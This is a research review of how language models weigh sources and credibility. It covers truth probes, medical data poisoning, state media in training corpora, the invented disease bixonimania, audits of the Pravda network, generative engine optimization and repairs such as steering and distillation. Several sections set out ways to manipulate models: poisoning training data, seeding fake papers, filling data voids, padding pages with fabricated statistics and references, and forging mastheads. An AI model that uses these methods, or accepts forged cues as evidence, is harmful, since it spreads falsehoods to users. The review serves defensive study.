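A truth probe is a linear probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. If text that merely looked reliable scored higher on the probe, the model's representation of truth would depend on marks of origin.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested linear probes on 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. They had a language model rewrite every pair as textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical shorthand and casual chat. Probes trained on the textbook versions scored the correct answer above the wrong one 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That rate fell by 9.5 points in the other styles, 3 points in unfamiliar medical specialties, and 12 and 21 points on two other collections of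 exam questions.

The 9.5-point loss is about a third of the probes' advantage over guessing, though the researchers call the probes largely robust to style. The larger losses on other exams suggest that the probes also learned how one exam's wrong answers are written.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger dependence on wording in ten models. The researchers added typos, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. True and false statements generally became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary training data, even when the researchers trained new probes on the altered text. Some of this loss may not be due to style, because typos can also garble the names that a statement depends on.

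Both studies measure how well probes separate true from false statements within a style. They don't directly test whether formal writing raises the score of every statement, including false ones. In one model tested by Mishra and colleagues, the best cutoff between correct and wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, which suggests that style may shift scores generally. A cutoff chosen for textbook prose could therefore accept or reject nearly everything in another style.

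The evidence on sources is thinner. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that truth directions are sensitive to context, and warns that a probe may pick up commonly held beliefs instead of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a direction for what people in a historical era believed was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so belief and truth can be represented separately. By analogy, a model might represent "a good source says so" separately from "this is true". Kumar and Chopra found little overlap between their authority direction and those for emotional tone and the assistant persona, but didn't compare it with a truth direction. A direct test would put the same claim under the Reuters and *National Enquirer* mastheads and check whether its truth score changes.

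### One location or several

Several studies place the influence of a cue in the second half of the network.

| Cue | Model | Layers where it takes effect at the final token |
|---|---|---|
| Masthead | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19–21 of 28 |
| Physician's hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 17 of 32 |
| Physician's hint | Gemma 2 9B | 28 of 42 |
| Physician's hint | Qwen3 8B | 29 of 36 |
| User's opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | About 19 of 32 |

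Pradhan and Goley patched an analyst's message and found a similar depth, at layers 46 to 52 of 64. This agreement is weak evidence about sources in particular, because models tend to arrive at any answer in their later layers. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama no opinion, its preference for the correct answer emerged at about the same depth.

Kumar and Chopra's shift from source to user worked much earlier in Qwen3.5, at layer 5 of 64, where they altered the note itself. The early and late results would be consistent if the model encodes who is speaking as it reads the note, but that information affects the answer only many layers later. No study has followed one cue through both stages.

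It is also unknown whether the masthead and "verified source" cues depend on the same representation. The masthead study used models that read images, and its low-credibility direction comes from judgments about outlets. The verified-source directions come from trivia answers in other models, and they had almost no effect in Gemma 4. Researchers could test whether the two kinds of direction overlap by fitting both in one model, then removing each in turn and testing both cues.

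## False text that looks trustworthy

A forged cue, such as a copied masthead or an imitation of a newspaper's web address, makes the genuine cue a less reliable sign of trustworthy text on other pages too.

Suppose that genuine pages with the Northvale Institute's name are right 90% of the time. Forgers copy the name onto pages that are right only 10% of the time, since they mostly choose false claims. If forgeries make up a fifth of all pages with the name, the name's reliability is:

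0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.8 (0.74 ÷ 0.26). A model that learned the old rate still gives claims under the institute's name a 90% probability of being true, although about 26 in 100 are now false instead of about 10. It stays overconfident until its developer retrains it.

The average can also hide subjects on which the institute's name is much less reliable. Forgers might produce a fifth of the institute's pages overall but four fifths of those about the sleeping tablet. Claims about the tablet under the institute's name would then be true only 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of the time, so the name would be evidence against them.

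Retraining helps only if the new training text exposes the forgeries. In the experiments with invented outlets, models learned how reliable a source was from whether it agreed with other text, so forged pages that agree with one another could keep the name they carry looking reliable.

False text can reach a chatbot's answers through the model's training data, a search run when a user asks a question, or another model's output.

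### Small amounts in training data

Alber and colleagues tested the first route in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, they added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to draw them out. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

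Text that makes up a tiny share of a dataset can be a large share of what the dataset contains on one subject. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, a public training dataset, and found that depression, strokes and blood pressure came up most often, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. The same number of false pages would therefore make up a much larger share of the text on an obscure drug than of the text on depression. The experiment measures the harm from false content but doesn't show whether misinformation in the style of a medical journal does more damage than the same claims in the style of a forum.

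Text can also become more credible by losing its marks of origin. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, looked for Chinese state-coordinated news in training data. In CulturaX, an open dataset, more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched either state-scripted news articles or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party app. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. After further training on the scripted news, an open-weight model gave answers more favourable to the state.

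False text can look trustworthy without anyone forging anything. Newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repeat the same phrases until they look like common knowledge, and the model then has no label of origin that would lead it to discount them. "Large language models separate the message from the messenger," a member of the team told Princeton SPIA (2026), the university's school of public affairs.

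The team audited commercial models in 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the memory test, in which a model is given half of a distinctive state-media phrase and has to complete it. Newer models succeeded substantially more often. This shows that they have memorized more of the text, but not that they treat it as true.

### An eye disease that nobody has

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly gives computer users sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. They described it in two blog posts and in two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* tells the story, drawing on a 2026 report in *Nature*.

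By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions about eyelid colour that didn't mention the disease.

The team filled the papers with clues. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* and Mind Matters list several that Smithsonian magazine leaves out.

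| Clue | What it is |
|---|---|
| The lead author's name translates as "lying loser" | Provenance artifact (byline) |
| Thanks to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" | Provenance artifact (acknowledgements) |
| Money from the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" and the "Galactic Triad" | Provenance artifact (funding statement) |
| The ending "-mania", which doctors use only for psychiatric conditions | Content evidence |
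| The sentence "this entire paper is made up" | Content evidence |

Most of the clues that the papers were false are marks of origin. A model that checked the source closely would have rejected the papers as quickly as one that checked the medical claims. If the papers' appearance did lead the models to accept them, the cause was their general resemblance to scientific papers, much as the format of a clinical note seems to make models more likely to accept false medical claims.

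The models may never have seen the clues. A search tool often gives a model a few passages instead of a whole document, which may leave out the acknowledgements at the end. The experiment also had no control version. No page discussed bixonimania before the hoax, so nothing contradicted the papers, and the blog posts alone might have produced the same answers.

The episode also doesn't show whether the chatbots got the claim from training or from search. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to trace how training data turns into answers, but the chatbots were repeating the claim within a few months. That is quick for a new page to reach a released product through training, so at least some of the early answers probably came from search.

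### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda, named after the Russian word for "truth", is a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

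In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported a NewsGuard audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that Pravda had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about 33% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%, according to The Decoder's breakdown.

Sadeghi and Blachez conclude that the Pravda network publishes articles to influence AI models, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming". They cite its output of 3.6 million articles in 2024 and quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan's remark shows that someone had the idea, but it isn't evidence of what Pravda's operators intended or achieved.

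In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offer data voids as another explanation. A *data void* is a topic that reliable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever exists. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. This gave 416 answers, 32 per question.

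| Questions | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on well-known, widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's audit | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| 5 on detailed claims, modelled on Pravda stories | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian missile? | 160 | 20 |

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All of the Pravda citations were in answers to the narrower questions, which fits the idea of data voids, though there were only three general questions to compare them with.

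The two headline figures also come mostly from different chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited Pravda, so a visible link to the network didn't contribute to its errors. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda but seldom supported a false claim.

### Why 33% and 5% can both be right

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The first two points could matter a great deal, but the third probably matters less. In a similar audit in June 2024, NewsGuard scored 570 answers, of which 152 stated a false claim without a disclaimer and 29 repeated one with a disclaimer. Leaving out the 29 would have lowered the published rate from 31.75% to 26.7%, still far above 5%.

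Deliberate seeding would explain why a false page exists, and a data void explains why a search returns it to the model. Lawfare and the analysis site Riddle both treat the two explanations as compatible. In the forgery calculation, a publisher with a small share of all pages could still control nearly all the pages on one narrow subject.

Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the same events. That is evidence against careful targeting but not against flooding, since bulk republishing will fill many voids even if no one targets them.

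The researchers' results make it less likely that Pravda has changed what chatbots say about well-covered events. Because they tested ordinary chatbots connected to search engines, they can't show whether the remaining errors came from training or from search. Repeating the questions with search turned off would help separate the two.

Later audits used more answers but chose their questions very differently. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers that five models gave about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

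GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that named the source and cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%.

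One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different answers. In one it found no evidence for the claim, and in another it stated the capture as fact.

The largest audit is the most reassuring. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on questions built from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers aligned with it, and the rate was lower still on ordinary questions about Ukraine.

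| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers that supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, some general and some obscure | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by one propaganda organisation | About 17% |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda themes | Under 10% |

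*Each audit has its own definition of support, and the first figure may include answers with caveats.*

The choice of questions explains the differences between audits better than sample size, which Greene and Shapiro say is the main reason earlier work overstated the problem. Sample size alone can't explain them, because the audit with the fewest answers per model doesn't consistently have the highest or lowest rate of false claims. False claims are rare in answers about well-covered subjects and fairly common in answers about subjects without coverage. Only the companies that run the chatbots could say how often real users ask about subjects without coverage.

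GDI also ran a small test of whether the suspect sites were responsible. Before it blocked 191 of them, such sites appeared in the search results for 30 of Claude's 34 answers; afterward, they appeared for only 1. Yet Claude agreed with the claims about as often with the sites blocked (10 of 34 answers) as without the block (13 of 34). The numbers are too small to rule out a benefit, but the claims may have reached Claude through other pages that repeated them.

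### Retrieved, cited and believed

A chatbot can retrieve a false page in a search, list it as a source, or treat its claims as true. Most studies of how publishers can gain visibility in AI search measure whether a page is listed as a source.

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave the field its name, generative engine optimization. For each query they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then edited one of the five pages and measured how much of the answer cited it:

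visibility = sum over sentences citing the page of (words × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ all words in the answer

The exponential gives earlier sentences more weight. In an answer of four 20-word sentences, a page cited only in the first sentence would score 20 × e^(−1/4) ÷ 80 = 0.19, and a page cited only in the last would score 20 × e^(−1) ÷ 80 = 0.09. The researchers then scaled the scores so that the five pages' scores added up to 100%.

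| Edit to the page | Visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Quotations added | 27.2% |
| Statistics added | 25.2% |
| More fluent prose | 24.7% |
| References added | 24.6% |
| Technical terms added | 22.7% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| More keywords from the query | 17.7% |

In one example, the edit credited a figure for Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132%. Martinez (2026) points out in a survey of the field, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, that the experiment did not strictly require added statistics or references to be true. The edits could therefore act as forged signs of reliability.

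This result can be reconciled with Wan and colleagues' finding that adding references to a passage did not make the model more likely to choose its answer over a conflicting one. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how many words the model devoted to a page, not which answer it gave. More quotations and figures give the model more to report, even if they make it no more likely to accept the page's conclusion.

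The gain also depends on the competing pages. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, the page Google had ranked fifth gained 115% and the top page lost 30%. Martinez describes a later test by Puerto and colleagues in which only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject helped significantly, none of them in question answering.

All of this assumes that the search has already found the page, and *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most research in the field makes the same assumption. Martinez breaks the chance of a citation into three parts:

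P(cited) = P(the chatbot searches) × P(retrieved, if it searches) × P(cited, if retrieved)

Suppose the three probabilities are 80%, 10% and 30%, which multiply to 2.4%. An edit that raises the third to 36% but lowers the second to 8% reduces the overall probability to 2.3%. Kim and colleagues found such losses in a test with 171,003 documents, where rewriting the body of a page reduced its presence among the top 20 results by about 9% and its final citations by 6%.

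ChatGPT also retrieves many more pages than it cites. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded 1,600 runs of ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, which retrieved about 23 main results per answer and cited 6.5 pages. Of the pages retrieved for a question, 44.5% appeared in only one of 20 identical runs, so a single check is weak evidence of whether a false page will appear.

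Martinez reports an audit by Vykopal and colleagues in which credible sources made up 71% to 86% of citations, depending on the assistant and topic. In another audit, by Kirsten and colleagues, 53% of the sites cited in Google's AI summaries did not appear in the first ten ordinary search results. A site can therefore be cited without ranking high in ordinary search, and a high rank does not guarantee a citation.

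In CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence*, Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, writes that the foundation's research found state-aligned propaganda cited in 57% of AI answers about current conflicts. That figure depends on a broad definition of propaganda that includes Qatar's Al Jazeera, which appeared in answers to 70% of neutral questions about Israel and Gaza.

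Availability limits which sources a model can choose before any learned trust affects the choice. A preference for Reuters over an unknown site has no effect when the search returns only the unknown site. Siskind goes further and argues that models choose sources by availability and not by credibility, because many leading American newspapers use paywalls or block AI crawlers. That goes too far, since swapping publishers' names changes which article a model cites.

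A model can cite a site without accepting its claims. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, only 4 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. About 20 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, and about 10 presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it some credibility without endorsing it. GDI also found that Claude sometimes used search results without citing them, so counting links would miss part of a site's influence.

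### When one model's output becomes another's evidence

In the June 2024 audit, NewsGuard used 19 false stories from a network of 167 websites linked to Dougan. The sites used AI to write their articles and posed as American local newspapers, with names such as "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post". Chatbots failed to recognise them as fronts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The forged cue was a newspaper's name, and the chatbots used articles written by other AI models as evidence.

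Such text is sometimes poorly disguised. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 websites in an AI-driven influence campaign and found that articles on 50 of them still contained pieces of the instructions given to the model. One leaked instruction was to talk about Putin positively. Leaked instructions are strong content evidence against a page, but publishers can easily remove them.

Martinez describes a study by Allaham and Diakopoulos of 19,154 pages cited by AI search, in which a detector labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate, so this isn't a rate of misinformation. But several of the cited pages may be rewrites of one original, which matters because repetition can outweigh a source's rank.

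People can also pass false claims along. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* recounts that three researchers in India cited the bixonimania preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers let AI tools compile their references without checking them, according to aicentral. Until the retraction, a model searching for the disease could have found a genuine journal article that supported its existence, though the evidence behind it was still the same two invented papers.

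A viral thread warning about the bixonimania hoax falsely claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease. aicentral traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day, which is unrelated to bixonimania.

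## Repairs and whether they preserve justified trust

Making a model reject more false claims is easy if it may also reject true ones. A useful repair has to achieve *selective discernment*, which means reducing trust in bad evidence without reducing trust in good evidence. Suppose a model reads 100 sound claims and 100 claims that contradict their own numbers, and two teams each try to repair it.

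| | Sound claims accepted | Flawed claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 80% | 70% |
| After the first repair | 80% | 25% |
| After the second repair | 35% | 25% |

Both repairs cut acceptance of flawed claims by 45 percentage points, so they would score the same on a test containing only flawed claims. Over all 200 claims, the first repair raises the model's accuracy from 55% to 77.5%, while the second leaves it at 55% because the model now doubts sound claims as well as flawed ones.

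The word of a reliable source is good evidence, so a repair that made a model ignore sources altogether would also fail, unless the text already contained everything the source could add.

### Instructions in the prompt

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions on the workplace threads in which impossible statistics had made an analyst more influential. The first told the models to evaluate all sources critically. The second told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that weren't. The third was a checklist of the exact tests needed, such as the width of a confidence interval and the smallest possible p-value. The checklist is unrealistic as a defence because its writer must already know the flaw, but it shows the most an instruction could achieve.

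The first instruction had no meaningful effect. The second reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.04 to 0.24 on the index, where 1 means the model adopts the analyst's figure. But it also reduced the influence of valid statistics in every model. The table shows the index before and after the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
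| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

No model passed a strict test of selective discernment, but GPT-5.4 came close, and the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, by 0.05 to 0.21. Pradhan and Goley's description of the result as blanket scepticism is therefore too harsh. In OLMo and Qwen the checklist failed differently, by making the analyst more influential whether or not the statistics were possible.

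Zhang and colleagues had more success with track records, which some models could compare correctly but hardly used. They added text to all 500 scenarios and again measured how much the models' choices changed when two sources swapped records.

| Added to the scenario | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | 0.2 | 0.8 |
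| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a rule for weighing evidence | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule, which was the same in every scenario and contained no hint of the answer, added 39.2 and 47.2 points to the measure of how much the model used track records, while organising the facts made little difference. Greater doubt alone couldn't produce the rule's gains, because the measure rises only when choices follow the better record. Accuracy also stayed at 100% when a trusted check settled the matter.

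The contrast with the checklist is probably due to how much work was left to the model. Zhang and colleagues supplied ready-to-use facts and a way to weigh them, whereas Pradhan and Goley's models still had to test a number buried in one of four messages.

The method doesn't work everywhere. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect of track records never exceeded 0.6 points, although the rule raised the model's response to independent evidence from 36.2 to 58.2 points. In Qwen3.5-27B, adding the rule to the organised facts made the model 11.8 points less responsive to when an event was observed. Outside an experiment, someone would also have to find the track records.

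Other instructions worked only in part. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repeated tables, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. Song and colleagues told shopping agents that a product's web address had no relation to its price, which changed the agents' choice of preferred shops by no more than 1.3 points. Telling them that the shop they avoided was usually cheap reduced their choice of preferred shops by 7 to 23 points, but this only replaces one assumption about a shop with another, which may be false.

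### A judge that reviews its own verdict

Yin and colleagues tested repairs for judge models that prefer wrong answers with fabricated references. With a *bias-aware* prompt, they warned the judge about this preference before it read the answers. In *self-debiasing*, the judge gave a verdict, examined it for bias, and then decided again. The researchers also tried an external critic, a smaller model that others had trained to detect four different biases.

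| Correct verdicts | No repair | Warning beforehand | External critic | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 61.8% | 65.6% |

Self-debiasing corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 errors, while the warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, the judge identified a reference as fabricated and the claim as false, then labelled its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Pradhan and Goley found the same gap between detecting a fault and acting on it.

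These figures can't show whether a judge distinguishes genuine references from fake ones. The references always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that penalised every reference would also have scored well. Adding genuine references to correct answers would test whether the warning makes a judge check references or simply penalise them all.

### Training against repetition

Schuster and colleagues also trained a model to stop treating a repeated table as new evidence. They used *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's probabilities. The teacher was the original Gemma 3 4B, which they left unchanged, and the student was a copy with a small set of trainable parameters. Both saw pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one of two conflicting tables appeared twice. The student's loss was:

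loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. If the teacher gives the first answer probability p and the student gives it q:

D = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

The first term keeps the student's source preferences close to the original ones. The second makes the student answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher would if the table appeared only once.

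Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer 60%. The student starts out identical to the teacher, so the first term is zero. When the rival table appears twice, the student gives the government's answer only 30%. D is then 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.7) = 0.19, and the loss is 0.8 × 0.19 = 0.15. If the student returns to 60%, the loss falls to zero. A student that gave every answer 50% would have a loss of 0.02, so the formula penalises ignoring sources only lightly when the teacher's preference is mild. The researchers finished with 200 training steps on the first term alone to retain more of the original preferences.

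Training used tables attributed to newspapers and ordinary people, while the test used government agencies and social media users. Together with a prompt about credibility, it gave these results, averaged over seven runs:

| Sources in conflict | Effect of repetition | Preference for government without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
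| Government against social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference in the first comparison, and the preference grew somewhat in the second. The student had never seen these types of source in training, so it had evidently learned something about repetition in general.

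This is good evidence that a repair can target one fault and leave most other behaviour intact. But the method uses the original model as its standard, so it preserves trust whether or not that trust was justified. If the teacher overrates government agencies, the student learns to do so too. The experiment also doesn't test whether the student still responds when a second source has made its own observation. Schuster and colleagues add that deleting duplicates would have worked in their simple setting, though real reports overlap in less obvious ways.

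Song and colleagues instead trained three small models on product pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time. Before this training, the models chose Amazon's product over an equally good one from eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time. Afterward, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time. Equal treatment is right when the products are equally good and the shop gives no other reason to choose. The test doesn't measure how the models choose when a shop's reputation is useful.

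### Credibility labels in retrieval

A retrieval system can assess sources before the model answers and attach a label to each document. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to use labels of high, medium and low credibility. In their tests, with the levels numbered 3, 2 and 1, they calculated the label from a document's relevance to the question, its age and the reliability of its source:

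credibility = the lower of [relevance − (age ÷ threshold, rounded down), but at least 1] and [source reliability]

If the threshold is a year, a highly relevant report that is 14 months old drops from 3 to 2. It is labelled medium if its source is reliable and low if not.

The training set had about 15,000 examples, each pairing labelled documents with an explanation by GPT-3.5 of how the documents supported the correct answer. One test mixed genuine news with articles that language models had written to support a wrong answer. Mistral 7B scored 0.20 without labels, 0.32 with labels in the prompt, and 0.61 after training. Labels did not reliably help models without this training, and Llama 2 70B's score fell from 0.43 to 0.28 when it received them.

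In the test, the labels were correct for every fake article because the researchers knew which ones they had generated. The training labels came from relevance scores alone, so the model seems to have learned to follow credibility labels whatever they are based on. This was useful in the test, but it could be harmful when the labels are wrong, as it was when a weak model labelled the citation chains.

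Someone has to assign the labels, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) set them by hand for eight types of source in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a weight, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. An AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, while a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 and moves above it.

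They tested this with ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which contained deliberately false or misleading claims. Among the top five results, the share on the right topic rose from 48% to 72%. The share from the ten misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two questions. That is a small drop given that every misleading document carried a low-weight label. The larger gain was in relevance rather than truthfulness, and with ten questions it's only suggestive.

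*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids human labels by estimating a document's credibility from its agreement with other documents, assuming that credible documents tend to cohere with one another. It then adds the estimate to the model's prompt or uses it to adjust the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text affects the processing of other parts. Like the trust that models learn from agreement during training, this method fails when many sites copy the same falsehood.

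Ratings organisations could supply labels instead, but one score per outlet is too coarse. Schuster and colleagues hold that no perfect hierarchy of sources exists independent of context. Whoever weights the sources therefore decides which institutions can be contradicted and by whom.

### Changing the activations

Kumar and Chopra removed a direction associated with endorsements, after subtracting any overlap with the model's assistant persona. The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer that a "verified source" endorsed, on trivia and a test of physical common sense.

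| Model | Trivia | Physical common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% → 5.2% | 57.3% → 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9% → 44.0% | 87.6% → 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% → 64.0% | 96.2% → 78.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% → 53.3% | 89.0% → 66.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 58.7% → 55.8% | 97.7% → 97.1% |

The researchers derived the direction from trivia, so the second column shows that the repair carries over to another task. They also tested endorsements placed in a system message or a retrieved document. There, removing a related direction, fitted only to wrong endorsements, still reduced agreement by about 20 to 31 points in the four models other than Gemma.

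They checked for general damage with 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 200 school mathematics problems. Accuracy changed by −4.0 to +0.5 points, and no change was statistically significant. Because the samples were small, the tests could not rule out losses of 6 to 14 points, depending on the model.

These results don't show whether the models still follow a source that is right, and Kumar and Chopra say they didn't test this. They fitted the direction to endorsements of both correct and wrong answers, so removing it may make a model unresponsive to both. They propose holding a claim fixed while varying who makes it, then separately varying whether the claim is true, which would supply the missing half of the two-by-two test.

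Liao and Cao steered a model away from trusting outlets' names by adding a low-credibility direction to pages from better-rated outlets. For badly sourced articles, this cut those outlets' advantage over tabloids by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44 points of log-odds. The model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing quality. For comparison, a prompt telling the model to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the advantage by 89%.

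| Better-rated outlets, probability of "credible" | Well-sourced article | Badly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99% | 83% |
| Steering | About 85% | 32% |
| Prompt to ignore the outlet | About 79% | 0.1% |

*The two approximate figures follow from the reported sensitivity to sourcing.*

The steering lowers the well-sourced article's log-odds by about 3.2 points and the badly sourced one's by 2.3, so it isn't selective on that scale, though it looks selective in percentages. This follows from the drop in sensitivity to sourcing. The prompt separates good articles from bad ones much better, but it also lowers trust in the good ones and instructs the model to disregard reputations that are mostly deserved. Liao and Cao acknowledge that their direction turns off the whole preference rather than correcting the rating of any one outlet. The model's overrating of the *Daily Mail*,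 for example, would need a separate repair.

### Forged cues that would still work

Only some of the experiments measured the loss of justified trust, and no repair stops every forgery. The last column is mostly inferred from how the repairs work.

| Repair | Was trust in good evidence measured? | Forgery likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of statistical flaws | Yes, and it fell in three of six models | An impossible number that the list doesn't cover |
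| Restated track records and a rule | Yes, use of the better record rose | An invented track record |
| Warning or self-review for judges | No | A forged cue that the warning doesn't mention |
| Distillation against repetition | Partly, against the original model | A false government name |
| Balanced shop training | No, products were equally good | A trusted shop's name outside the training pairs |
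| Credibility labels and source weights | Only with honest labels | A false page labelled as a government report |
| Agreement between documents | Not against coordinated falsehood | Many forged pages that tell the same story |
| Removing the authority direction | No | The same "verified source" note, in Gemma 4 |
| Steering against mastheads | Yes, and it fell | A copied masthead, with less force |

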